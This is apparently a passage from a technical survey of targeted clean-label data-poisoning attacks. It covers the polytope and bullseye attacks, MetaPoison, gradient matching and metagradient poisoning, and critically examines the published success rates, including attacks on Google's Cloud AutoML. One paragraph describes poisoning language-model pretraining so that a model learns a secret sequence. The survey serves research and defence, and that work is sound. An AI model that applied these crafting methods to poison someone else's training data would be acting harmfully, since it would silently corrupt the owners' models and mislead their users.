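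The target's position within the hull may also matter. Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that nothing in the polytope attack pushes the target further in once it has entered the hull, so the target tends to end up near the edge. Suppose there is only one feature, with poisons at 0 and 2 and the target at 0. The polytope loss is zero. On the victim, the target shifts relative to the poisons by an amount drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, so it stays inside the segment only half the time, when the shift is positive. With poisons at −1 and 1, the segment would be just as long, but the target would stay inside after every shift. With a tolerance $\rho$ of 0.5, the first arrangement would work three quarters of the time, so a good margin makes centering less important.

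The example overstates the benefit of the bullseye attack, because with only one feature, the segment extends in every direction the target might move. With a second feature, a shift at a right angle to the segment takes both targets equally far outside it. With five poisons and 500 features, the hull has four dimensions, and a shift in a random direction would have on average less than one percent of its squared length within them. If networks differed at random, centering would protect the target from very little of the shift.

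Equal weights could also help by averaging out errors. Suppose each poison's position in the victim's feature space is off by an independent error of similar size. The squared error of the weighted average is then proportional to $\sum_jc_j^2$, which is 1 if one poison has all the weight and 1/5 if five poisons share it equally. The errors are probably not independent, since the same network produces all of them, so the benefit would be smaller.

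Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether equal weights work better than other fixed weights, to rule out that the benefit comes only from no longer searching for weights. They compared the bullseye attack with nine versions that used unequal weights, and measured evenness by the entropy of the weights, which is at most 2.32 bits for five poisons. Versions with more even weights generally succeeded more often, especially on unfamiliar architectures. The weights in the polytope attack had an average entropy of about 1.70 bits, roughly that of three equally weighted poisons. The test supports equal weights but does not show whether they help by centering the target or by averaging out errors, because both effects increase with evenness.

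### Results on networks the attacker has not seen

Zhu and colleagues compared the collision and polytope attacks in the frog experiment. They trained three surrogate networks for each of six architectures and crafted the poisons on all 18 at once, randomly switching off some neurons to add variety. The victims were new networks of the same six architectures, trained with different seeds, and two networks with architectures absent from the surrogates, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. They targeted 50 frog photographs, one at a time, and always altered the same five ship images. They trained only the last layer of each victim on the poisoned images.

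The collision attack never succeeded more than 50 percent of the time on any victim, while the polytope attack came close to 50 percent or exceeded it on most of them. Both attacks used the same poison budget, perturbation bound, surrogates and targets, so this is good evidence that the looser rule transfers better. However, the conditions favored both attacks. The victims overfitted by design, six of the eight victim architectures were also used as surrogates, and the surrogates were trained on the same 48,000 photographs as the victims' feature extractors.

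Zhu and colleagues relaxed the last of these conditions in another test with 12 surrogates of four architectures. They trained the surrogates on 2,400 images of each class and the victims on sets that contained half of those images or none. When the two sets had no images in common, polytope poisons still worked on some architectures not used as surrogates, and they transferred better to large networks, such as DPN92 and DenseNet121, than to small ones, such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. The larger networks may have been more vulnerable because they overfit more.

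Aghakhani and colleagues then tested their attack on the same frogs and ships. They report that bullseye improved the success rate by "7.44%" on average with frozen features. They mean percentage points, as elsewhere they describe the difference between 57.75 and 51.25 percent as 6.5 percent. The average covers all iterations of the attack rather than the final results alone. It is also for a variant that averages the poisons' features over three random draws of switched-off neurons, so not all of the gain comes from equal weights.

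When the surrogates and the victims shared only half of their training images, the same variant was still 8.56 points better than the polytope attack. With no overlap, the plain bullseye attack was hardly better than the polytope attack, and both succeeded only 20 to 25 percent of the time. Equal weights seem to help when feature spaces differ moderately, but they do not make up for surrogates trained on entirely different images.

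Bullseye's gain in speed is larger and easier to interpret. With frozen features and 4,000 iterations, the polytope attack took an average of 1,002 minutes (about 17 hours) per target, compared with 47 minutes for plain bullseye and 88 for the variant with three draws. About 15 of those 17 hours went to finding the best weights for every surrogate, which the polytope attack has to do before each small change to the images. Speed also affects which attacks researchers test. Xu and colleagues left out the polytope attack because one attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for bullseye and 40 for collision.

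Aghakhani and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs of classes, with five targets for each pair and eight victims. The average success rate was 41 percent, compared with 47 percent for the 50 frogs in the original frog-to-ship experiment, so that pair was slightly easier than average. Success varied widely with the intended class, and only 59 of 360 attempts succeeded when it was "airplane". Five targets are too few to judge a single pair, since the five frog-to-ship targets gave 35 successes in 40 attempts, far above the rate for all 50 frogs.

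Collision can do badly even when the attacker has the victim's own feature extractor and so does not depend on a surrogate. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested the attacks on a ten-class task in which the attacker knew the pre-trained network and altered 500 images. They ran 20 trials at each perturbation bound. At bounds of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255, collision succeeded in 15, 25 and 35 percent of trials, respectively, and bullseye in 100, 100 and 95 percent. The gap is too large to be chance, even with so few trials.

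Some of feature collision's low success on unfamiliar networks may therefore come from the weakness of the attack rather than from poor transfer, since it may not work reliably even when the attacker knows the feature space. The perfect score that Shafahi and colleagues reported is consistent with this, because their task had only two classes, a last layer that was certain to fit the poison, and photographs with many more pixels in which to hide the changes.

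### Several photographs of one object

All these attacks aim at one particular image, but a deployed model may see the same object from another angle. Aghakhani and colleagues adapted the bullseye attack to this case by replacing the target's features with an average over several photographs:

$$\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\phi(x^{t}_{l})-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(p_j)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The researchers tried to make networks label cars as "frog", using a collection of cars photographed every three or four degrees through a full turn. They kept only the 14 cars that clean networks recognized with more than 90 percent accuracy, and tested the poisons on angles that the attack had not used. The attacker altered five training images whether the attack used one photograph of the target car or five. With frozen features, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on the unused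 angles by more than 16 points, to 49.56 percent. When the victim trained all its layers, the gain was 12 points.

The hull argument only partly supports this method. If the two averages match on the victim, "frog" has the same average lead on the car photographs as on the poisons. That average is positive, but photographs from some angles can still fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The method works best when the photographs are close together in feature space, because a change that moves their average then moves all of them.

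### When the features move

Zhu and colleagues found that a hull built only in the last layer's feature space almost never works once the victim fine-tunes all its layers, which lets the features change.

Shafahi and colleagues had already found a partial fix for the collision attack. Before optimizing each poison, they blended a faint copy of the target into the base image, at 30 percent opacity, and they used about 50 poisons made from different base images. In one task, the network labeled the target bird a dog in about 60 percent of trials. Training moved the target's features in among those of the intended class, while the last layer's boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. The blending made it harder for the network to tell the poisons from the target, and the variety of base images kept it from learning one simple difference between them. The attack failed when they left out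 the blending, the variety or the optimization. However, each poison contains a faint image of the target, which a careful reviewer might notice.

Zhu and colleagues kept the smaller budget of five poisons and built a hull at several depths of the network. They divided each surrogate into blocks and added up the polytope losses at the output of each one:

$$L_{\text{multi-layer}}=\sum_{l=1}^{n}L_{\text{polytope}}(\phi_{1:l}),$$

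where $\phi_{1:l}$ is the part of the network from the first block to block $l$. They reason that a classifier built on early features generalizes less well, so poisons have a better chance of misleading it about the target. The extra depths also act like additional, simpler surrogates. The proposition does not cover this version of the attack, because training changes the features at every depth. But the victims started from pre-trained networks and used a small step size, so their features probably stayed fairly close to the original ones.

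The multi-layer attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on the four surrogate architectures but remained weak on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from theirs. Aghakhani and colleagues applied equal weights at the same depths and raised the average success rate over eight victim models by 18.25 points, or by 26.75 points with three random draws. On three of the four unfamiliar architectures, the gains were about 18 and 24 points, respectively, but neither variant transferred to GoogLeNet.

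These gains are larger than those with frozen features, but they partly reflect bullseye's faster convergence. Aghakhani and colleagues stopped every attack after 1,500 iterations, whereas Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000, so the polytope attack might have narrowed the gap somewhat with more iterations. The comparison is still fair for an attacker with limited computing time, because 1,500 iterations took 1,180 minutes for the polytope attack, 15 for plain bullseye and 98 for bullseye with three draws.

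## Poisons aimed at the training process

The polytope attacks surround the target with poisons in a feature space that exists before the attack begins. A victim trained from scratch has no such space. The attacker can still surround the frog with altered ships in his surrogate's feature space, but no victim will use that space, and each victim has thousands of training steps in which to learn features that separate the altered ships from the frog.

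Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from scratch, with altered dog photographs as poisons and birds as targets. It failed at every poison budget. Geiping and colleagues put the collision and bullseye objectives into their own crafting procedure and altered one percent of CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, collision succeeded 1.25 percent of the time and bullseye 3.75 percent. On a six-layer network with a bound of 32/255, the rates were 52.5 and 78.75 percent. Shallow networks may learn similar features in every run, and a large perturbation may make the poison's pixels resemble the target. Because both the network and the bound changed, the comparison can't separate these explanations. On ResNet-18, the attacker needed an objective that takes training into account.

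### Looking two steps ahead

Instead of differentiating through all of the roughly 100,000 steps of a training run, the MetaPoison attack of Huang and colleagues differentiates through two.

In the frog example, one crafting step would go as follows. The attacker keeps 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from nearly untrained to well trained. He copies the parameters $\theta_0$ of each one and trains the copy for two steps on data that include the current poisons:

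$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_1).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. He computes the attacker's loss at $\theta_2$, which measures how far the copy is from labeling the frog "ship". Both steps used the ships' pixels, so he can differentiate backwards through them to find how each pixel affected this loss. He averages these gradients over the 24 surrogates, adjusts the ships slightly and brings them back within the bounds. He then discards the copies and trains every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Any surrogate that has finished its schedule restarts from new random values. He repeats all this 60 times, which takes about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons.

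Spreading the surrogates over the training schedule matters because the victim model trains on the poisons in every epoch. The poisons have to push its parameters toward the attacker's goal both when it has learned almost nothing and when it already fits most of its data.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, simulating anywhere from two to nine training steps worked about equally well. One step gave worse poisons, and twelve gave slightly better ones. They cite earlier proofs that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the simulation short falls exponentially with the number of steps, while numerical errors grow with every step. A longer simulation also fits the poisons more closely to one particular run, which the victim will not repeat.

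The poisons do not need to change the target's label within two training steps, because their small effects add up over the tens of thousands of steps in a victim's training. In an attack with frogs as poisons and an airplane as the target, the average loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4. This loss is negative only when the network chooses the intended class, so on average the surrogates still did not choose it. The surrogate loss stopped improving after about 25 rounds of crafting, but success on newly trained victims kept rising for up to 200 rounds, so an attacker who watched only the surrogates would have stopped too early.

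The resulting poisons work differently from collision poisons. Huang and colleagues plotted the last-layer features of a pre-trained network before fine-tuning, and the poisons did not overlap the target. In a network trained from scratch, the target's features moved over the epochs from its own class into the poisons' class. The poisons' features were among those of the target's class in the early layers and joined their own class only in the last layer. This suggests that the poisons share features with the target at many depths, although each plot shows a single successful attack in two dimensions.

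### The effect of a new initialization

Poisons crafted on one surrogate overfit to it, so MetaPoison uses several. Its success rate rose with the number of surrogates until it leveled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random values also seemed to help. Across 100 victim training runs, the success rate was 60 percent with these restarts and 51 percent when each surrogate kept its original starting values. If each figure comes from 100 victims, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 9-point gain could easily be chance, although Huang and colleagues call it significant.

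Even with 24 surrogates, the victim's seed can determine whether a poison works. The researchers crafted 500 poisoned dogs against one bird and trained 300 victims on them. The victims' losses were spread around zero, so about half of the networks labeled the bird a dog. When the researchers repeated the crafting with other seeds, for six sets of poisons in all, the distributions of losses overlapped almost perfectly, which suggests that the variation came mostly from random choices in the victim's training rather than in the crafting.

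A new initialization therefore acted like noise around an average that the attacker could shift. If the losses follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the transfer rate over seeds is

$$T=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average loss of zero gives 50 percent, one standard deviation below zero gives 84 percent, and two give 98 percent. The attacker can't control the noise, but he can try to push the average so low that the noise rarely matters.

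A larger poison budget lowered the loss. Huang and colleagues trained 72 victim networks at each of three budgets, with the same bird as the target. Without poisons, every network finished with a positive loss. When poisons made up 0.5 percent of the data, the losses were near zero, and at 5 percent they were nearly all negative. The training and validation accuracy curves looked the same at all three budgets, so the owner would not have noticed the attack.

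In the main experiments, a one percent budget gave success rates between 40 and 90 percent on every architecture and pair of classes tested, with ten targets for each pair and six victims for each target. On ResNet20, with dogs as poisons and birds as targets, the rate was 72 percent. The researchers crafted 5,000 poisons together and used random subsets of them, which favored the attacker. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from such a set worked better than 500 crafted as a separate set. The researchers suggest that the larger problem is easier to optimize. The result also means that an attacker does not need to get every poison into the dataset.

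### New recipes and architectures

To test whether their poisons worked under other training settings, Huang and colleagues crafted poisoned dog images on a six-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers. They trained the surrogates with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no regularization or augmentation, then varied these settings for the victims. At a one percent poison budget, they targeted ten bird images and trained 30 victims for each, so each success rate is based on 300 training runs. Augmentation and large changes in the learning rate or batch size lowered success somewhat, but not substantially. The small effect of augmentation surprised the researchers because it randomly crops and mirrors the poisons during the victim's training.

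With the same budget and basic settings, the researchers also tested how well poisons transferred between three architectures, the six-layer network, VGG13 and ResNet20. Poisons crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on the other two, about as often as on new ResNet20 networks. Poisons crafted on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. VGG13 therefore looks like a poor surrogate, since ResNet20 was usually vulnerable to poisons crafted on its own architecture. The researchers suggest this may be because VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which may regularize the crafting.

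They also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers on customers' data without revealing the architecture or training recipe. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a poison budget of 0.5 percent, the attack succeeded more than 15 percent of the time. This is good evidence that some poisons work on an unknown system, but a rate based on 20 models is imprecise. It is also far below the 70 percent that the poisons reached on known architectures with twice the budget.

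### Making the gradients agree

Geiping and colleagues put the compute MetaPoison needs at almost 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and estimate that it would take over 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. Their own attack, gradient matching, took less than four GPU-hours.

The idea follows from MetaPoison's look ahead if the attacker looks only one short step ahead. Let $g$ be the training gradient at $\theta_0$. After a step of size $\alpha$, the attacker's loss is approximately

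$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_0-\alpha g)\approx\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_0)-\alpha\,g^{\top}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_0).$$

The loss falls if $g$ points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's own loss. If the attacker could put the frog into the dataset under the label "ship", the victim would follow that second gradient directly. Since he can't, he alters the ships so that learning to call them ships moves the parameters in the same direction. Let $h$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, and let $G$ be the sum of the training gradients of the altered ships, each with its correct label. Both depend on $\theta$, and $G$ also depends on the changes $\Delta$ to the pixels. The attacker minimizes

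$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{h^{\top}G}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The gradients cover the parameters of all layers. During crafting, $\theta$ stays fixed at the values of one trained surrogate and only the pixels change. The attacker does not need simulated training steps or the clean part of the dataset, and for ImageNet can download a public pre-trained network instead of training one.

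The formula leaves out the lengths of the gradients because they vary greatly during training, and no fixed set of images could match them throughout. In a test on ResNet-18, the cosine objective succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for an objective that also included the lengths. But the second objective worked better for very narrow versions of the network.

Geiping and colleagues compared their attack, gradient matching, with MetaPoison at a one percent budget. On ResNet-18 with a bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90 percent of the time and MetaPoison 42.5 percent. On the six-layer network, the rates were 86.25 and 35 percent, but MetaPoison used a bound of 16/255 instead of 32/255 because it did worse at the larger bound. All five MetaPoison researchers also worked on gradient matching, so they knew how to run MetaPoison. But they had tuned it for a bound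 of 8/255 combined with a slight recoloring of the whole image, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

### What gradient matching assumes

The attack works on an unknown victim only if aligned gradients lower the attacker's loss, the alignment lasts as the parameters change, it appears in other training runs, and the clean images do not cancel it.

That alignment lowers the loss is a matter of calculus, provided that the steps are short enough. As before, $h$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss and $g$ that of the whole training loss. If $h$ changes by at most $M$ times the distance the parameters move, then

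$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\le\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,h^{\top}g+\frac{M\alpha^2}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

so the loss is certain to fall when

$$\alpha<\frac{2}{M}\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\cos(h,g).$$

Geiping and colleagues prove a slightly stricter version. (Their proposition inverts the ratio of the two lengths, but the proof has it right.) They conclude that if the cosine eventually stays above some positive number, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. For a network trained with cross-entropy whose last layer has adjustable offsets, this can happen only if the probability it assigns to "ship" approaches one. This is a very strong conclusion, but it depends on a very strong assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. The proof also covers only plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas real victims train on small random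 batches.

The attacker has checked the alignment only at his surrogate's parameters, but the victim passes through thousands of other values. With no limit on the perturbation, each poison could become a copy of the frog labeled as a ship, and the alignment would never fade because that image has the right gradient at every $\theta$. A tight bound prevents this and forces the attacker to rely on patterns that may be specific to the surrogate. Some of the alignment still lasts. Geiping and colleagues found that with a bound of 16/255, a surrogate trained for just 20 epochs could be enough to make good poisons, although the victims trained for 40. With the tighter bound of 8/255, success increased with longer training of the surrogate.

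They also trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data, and tracked the cosine between $h$ and the gradient of each batch. The average cosine was positive early in training for both networks. It stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, which means that ordinary training was making the clean network less likely to give the target the intended label. These averages are for whole batches, so they do not measure how fast the alignment of the poisons alone decays.

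The best evidence that the alignment appears in other training runs comes from victims with new random starting values. For each of ten targets, Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons on one ResNet-18 and trained eight new ones on the poisoned data. When neither the attacker nor the victims augmented the images, all 80 victims assigned the target to the intended class. Augmentation that the attacker had not accounted for reduced success far more than the new starting values did, to 32.5 percent. The rate rose to 91.25 percent when the attacker used the same kind of augmentation during crafting.

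Gradient matching thus needed only one surrogate, while MetaPoison needed many. Part of the reason may be that gradient matching used a perturbation bound twice MetaPoison's usual 8/255. Its objective may also be less specific to one network, because it only aligns gradient directions, while MetaPoison optimizes the loss after two particular training steps from particular parameters. Neither paper tests these explanations separately.

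A different architecture has different parameters, so the surrogate's gradient and the victim's are vectors in different spaces. For the attack to transfer, the relation between poisons and target has to carry over. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45 percent of the time on that architecture, 36 percent on the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8 percent on VGG11. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues found that poisons crafted on several architectures could also cause the intended error on others.

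The researchers also tested their attack on Cloud AutoML, this time with ImageNet. They altered 0.1 percent of the images by up to 32/255, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and trained the service's model on the altered dataset five times. They wanted the model to label one photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever". That label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, so the poisons clearly affected a system that the researchers could not inspect. But it was the top answer, the usual criterion for success, in only one run. The test also covered only a single target and used four times the perturbation bound of their tightest ImageNet tests.

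### The pull of the clean data

The crafting objective aligns only the poisons' gradient with the attacker's, but the victim follows the gradient of all its training data. Geiping and colleagues use the same symbol for the alignment of both gradients, which obscures this difference. The difference is important because training on clean frog photographs pushes the network to keep the target in the frog class, so their gradient usually opposes the attacker's.

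Suppose for simplicity that the target, the poisons and the clean data all have gradients of length one, and that the victim follows the sum of the last two. The attacker's progress per unit of step size is then the sum of two cosines. If the poisons' alignment is 0.8 on the surrogate and the clean data contribute −0.3, the net progress is

$$0.8-0.3=0.5,$$

and the attacker's loss falls. If the poisons' alignment on the victim is only 0.1 and the clean data pull just as hard, it is

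$$0.1-0.3=-0.2,$$

and the loss rises. The poisons still help the attacker in the second case, because without them progress would be −0.3, but they don't help enough. A positive alignment on the victim is therefore not sufficient, and in this example it would have to exceed 0.3.

Real gradients are not equally long, and the victim averages them over all its images. Let $b$ be the share of poisons, and let $g_p$ and $g_c$ be the average gradients of the poisons and the clean images. The progress is then

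$$b\,\lVert g_p\rVert\cos(h,g_p)+(1-b)\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos(h,g_c).$$

With a one percent budget and cosines of 0.8 for the poisons and −0.3 for the clean images, the poisons' average gradient would have to be 37 times as long as that of the clean images to offset it. The clean data must usually oppose the poisons much less than this, or such attacks would hardly ever work. Thousands of different photographs push the parameters in many directions, and most have little to do with one frog. If the clean cosine were −0.01, a length ratio of about 1.2 would be enough.

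The balance also changes from batch to batch. If one percent of the data are poisons and a batch holds 128 images, more than a quarter of the batches contain no poison, and in those batches only clean data determine the parameter update. This makes it more striking that the average batch in the poisoned ResNet-18 stayed aligned with the attacker's goal.

Geiping and colleagues also tested victim models trained on only part of the poisoned dataset. They removed clean and poisoned images at random, with five ImageNet runs per condition. The attack succeeded in all five runs when they removed half the images and in three when they removed 70 percent. When the surrogate was also trained on a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four runs with half the images removed and in three with 70 percent removed. The attack evidently doesn't depend on one exact set of clean images, though five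 runs are too few to measure how much removing images weakens it.

### Gradients through whole training runs

Both attacks avoid differentiating through a complete training run because doing so seemed impractical for deep networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do it exactly for large models and thousands of training steps.

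The main obstacle had been the memory needed to store the network's state at every training step, since differentiating backwards uses these states from last to first. Engstrom and colleagues store only a few states at a time and recompute the others by rerunning parts of the training, with all random choices fixed so that each rerun reproduces the same states. Under their simplest scheme, differentiating through a run of 2,048 steps would require storing about 22 states at a time and doing about as much computation as 12 training runs.

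The exact gradients were at first useless. For standard training recipes they were often infinite, and following them did not improve the result. The researchers traced this to the way the trained network depends on its data: a tiny change to some images can move the final parameters one way, and a slightly larger change can move them back. They measure the problem by training three times, on the original images, on images shifted by a small amount in some direction, and on images shifted twice as far. For each parameter $j$, let $\delta_j$ be its change after the first shift and $\delta'_j$ its further change after the second. The measure is

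$$\hat S=\sum_j w_j\,\operatorname{sign}(\delta_j)\operatorname{sign}(\delta'_j),$$

where the weights $w_j$ are proportional to each parameter's total change and add up to one. A value near 1 means that the parameters keep moving in the same direction, so a gradient is a useful guide. Wider layers, a scaled-down output and a different placement of batch normalization all raised the value, at a small cost in accuracy.

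Engstrom and colleagues then used the method for poisoning, but to lower overall accuracy rather than to have one chosen image misclassified. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5 percent, and the accuracy of a small ResNet-9 fell from 92 to 78 percent. An earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same rules. These rules let the attacker change labels as well as pixels, as long as the images remained valid. An attacker with that much freedom could cause a targeted error just by inserting the frog labeled as a ship. The result therefore shows that the optimization method is strong, but not how well it would work for clean-label poisons.

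An exact gradient describes only one training run, so the researchers started a new network from random values and reshuffled the data each time they adjusted the poisons. They recorded each network's accuracy before using it for the next adjustment, so every measurement tested the poisons on a seed that had not been used to make them. The large drop in accuracy therefore carried over to new initializations.

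They also tested the poisons with a different training recipe and small changes to the network. The poisons had been optimized for a smoother form of training that a real victim would have no reason to use. On a corresponding standard version, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent, so about seven tenths of the damage remained. The researchers report no test on a different family of architectures.

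Other researchers have since taken both approaches beyond image classifiers. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts gradient matching to the pretraining of language models. The attacker wants the model to learn a secret sequence of words without placing that sequence in the data, so he looks for other text with a similar training gradient. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so he optimizes the probabilities of words at each position and samples the poisoned text from them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) differentiates through training to attack models that predict numbers, and alters both the inputs and the correct answers.

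*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests a related kind of transfer in language models. Its method ranks training examples by their estimated influence on a model's behavior, then rewrites the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. A ranking computed on a small model, OLMo2-1B, also identified effective examples for three other models, some of them much larger or from different families. Using this ranking instead of one computed on the target model itself sometimes strengthened the effect of the rewriting and sometimes weakened it, depending on the model, the stage of training, and whether the highest- or lowest-ranked examples were rewritten. A selection of examples to alter can therefore transfer between models, but the paper does not settle when or why it does.

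## Crafting against many possible victims

An attacker who designs poisons on surrogates faces a problem familiar from ordinary machine learning. Someone who trains a classifier fits its parameters to a sample of images and hopes that it will also work on new images. The attacker fits the pixels of his ship photographs to a sample of networks and hopes that they will also work on new networks. His surrogates are the training sample, and the victims are the test sample. If $\ell_i(\Delta)$ is his loss on surrogate $i$, he can minimize only the average on the left, although he wants the average on the right to be low:

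$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_i(\Delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{\mathcal V}\big[\ell(\Delta)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the number of surrogates, and $\mathcal V$ again gives the probability of each kind of victim. Poisons with a low loss on the surrogates but a high loss on the victims have overfitted to the surrogates.

Zhu and colleagues argue that poisons crafted on arbitrarily many networks of the victim's type should also work on the victim. Limited memory and computing time make this impractical, so attackers have looked for substitutes. Some techniques sample more possible victims, some search harder for good poisons on the same surrogate, and some look for poisons that keep working when a network's parameters change.

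### What another surrogate adds

A toy calculation shows why a larger ensemble of surrogates soon stops helping. At each crafting step, the attacker adjusts the pixels along a gradient that he computes on his surrogates. Suppose that each surrogate's gradient equals the ideal one, averaged over all possible victims, plus an error $e_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors of any two surrogates have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

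$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big(m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

Averaging shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of the variance with one surrogate.

| Number of surrogates | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.20 |

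With a correlation of 0.6, six surrogates reduce the variance to 0.67, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.6. With a correlation of 0.2, two surrogates are enough to reach 0.6. Surrogates that share an architecture, a training set and a recipe probably make similar errors, so the attacker gains more from adding a different network than from adding another copy of the same network.

Geiping and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. They crafted poisons by gradient matching for the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a one percent budget, a perturbation bound of 8/255 and victims trained from scratch. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

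| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two networks of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Three more ResNet-18s may have helped against new ResNet-18s, though a ten-point difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. They did nothing against VGG11. Success on VGG11 rose from 8 to 35 percent only when the ensemble included two VGG11 networks, and that increase is far too large to be chance. (The smaller differences deserve little weight. For the single-surrogate attack on MobileNet-V2, Schwarzschild and colleagues list 25 percent rather than 36.)

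Geiping and colleagues conclude that a mixed ensemble easily overcomes the poor transfer to VGG11. This is true for an attacker who knows which architectures to include, but including them makes all three victims gray-box. The test does not show how the ensemble would do on a fourth architecture. It might do badly, as Zhu and colleagues' multi-layer attack did on GoogLeNet, which was not in that attack's ensemble.

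Extra surrogates also make crafting slower. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports times and success rates for an attack that builds on gradient matching. One surrogate gave a success rate of 80 percent in 157 seconds, two gave 83.5 percent, four gave 86.3 percent and eight gave 87.1 percent in 1,562 seconds. Each doubling at least doubled the time, and the last added less than a percentage point. Repeating the crafting with new network initializations took about as long and helped slightly less, with 81.7 percent for two initializations, 83.5 for four and 86.2 for eight. The toy calculation would predict this if new initializations add less variety than new architectures, but the differences are too small to establish that they do.

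### An ensemble test on frozen features

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested ensembles against victims that froze a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and trained only a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation bound was 8/255. In the ordinary version of each attack, the attacker crafted the poisons on one ResNet-18. The white-box victim used that same network, and the black-box victims used a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. In the ensemble version, the attacker crafted them on several architectures at once. The table gives the white-box success rate, then the black-box rate.

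| Attack | 50 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision, one surrogate | 23% / 7% | 59% / 5% | 93% / 17% |
| Collision, ensemble | 17% / 19.5% | 40% / 33% | 79% / 69% |
| Polytope, one surrogate | 24% / 8% | 38% / 2.5% | 49% / 5% |
| Polytope, ensemble | 22% / 22% | 33% / 28% | 47% / 37% |

With one surrogate, raising the budget from 50 to 250 poisons lifted the collision attack's success rate by 70 points on the network it was designed for (white-box), but by only 10 points on unknown networks (black-box). The ensemble greatly raised the black-box rate at every budget.

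It also lowered the collision attack's white-box rate, by 19 points at 100 poisons and 14 at 250, much as regularization makes a classifier fit its training data less closely. The polytope attack lost at most five points. Additional networks probably constrain the collision attack more because its objective is stricter.

With 250 poisons, the ensemble version of the collision attack also did much better than the ensemble version of the polytope attack. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse with five poisons. One possible reason for the difference is that the polytope attack may put most of its weight on a few poisons.

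It is doubtful whether VGG11 and MobileNetV2 were really unknown to the attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not name the architectures in the ensemble, but the only networks they list as trained on CIFAR-100 are ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. If the ensemble combined architectures from this list, it must have included at least one of the two black-box architectures. The success rates also suggest this, because at 50 poisons the ensemble attacks did about as well on the black-box victims as on the white-box one. The victims may therefore have been gray-box, or even white-box if the attacker used the same networks that the victims later froze.

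The budget of 250 is also extreme. The fine-tuning data contain 250 images per class, and the attacker takes all his base images from the intended class, so he would have altered every training image in it. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 a large budget. The standard errors for three of the four black-box rates at 250 poisons match 100 trials rather than the 200 used for smaller budgets, so those three rates may cover only one of the two victims. The jump from 5 to 33 percent at 100 poisons is better evidence that ensembles help, but it is equally unclear what the attacker knew in that case.

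### Varying a surrogate without training another

Dropout gives an attacker some of the variety of an ensemble without the extra memory. It normally switches off random neurons during training so that a network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Zhu and colleagues also used it while crafting poisons, so that each step used a slightly different network. They switched off each neuron with probability $p$ and multiplied the outputs of the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average output unchanged. With $p=0.25$, about three quarters of the neurons stay on and their outputs grow by a third.

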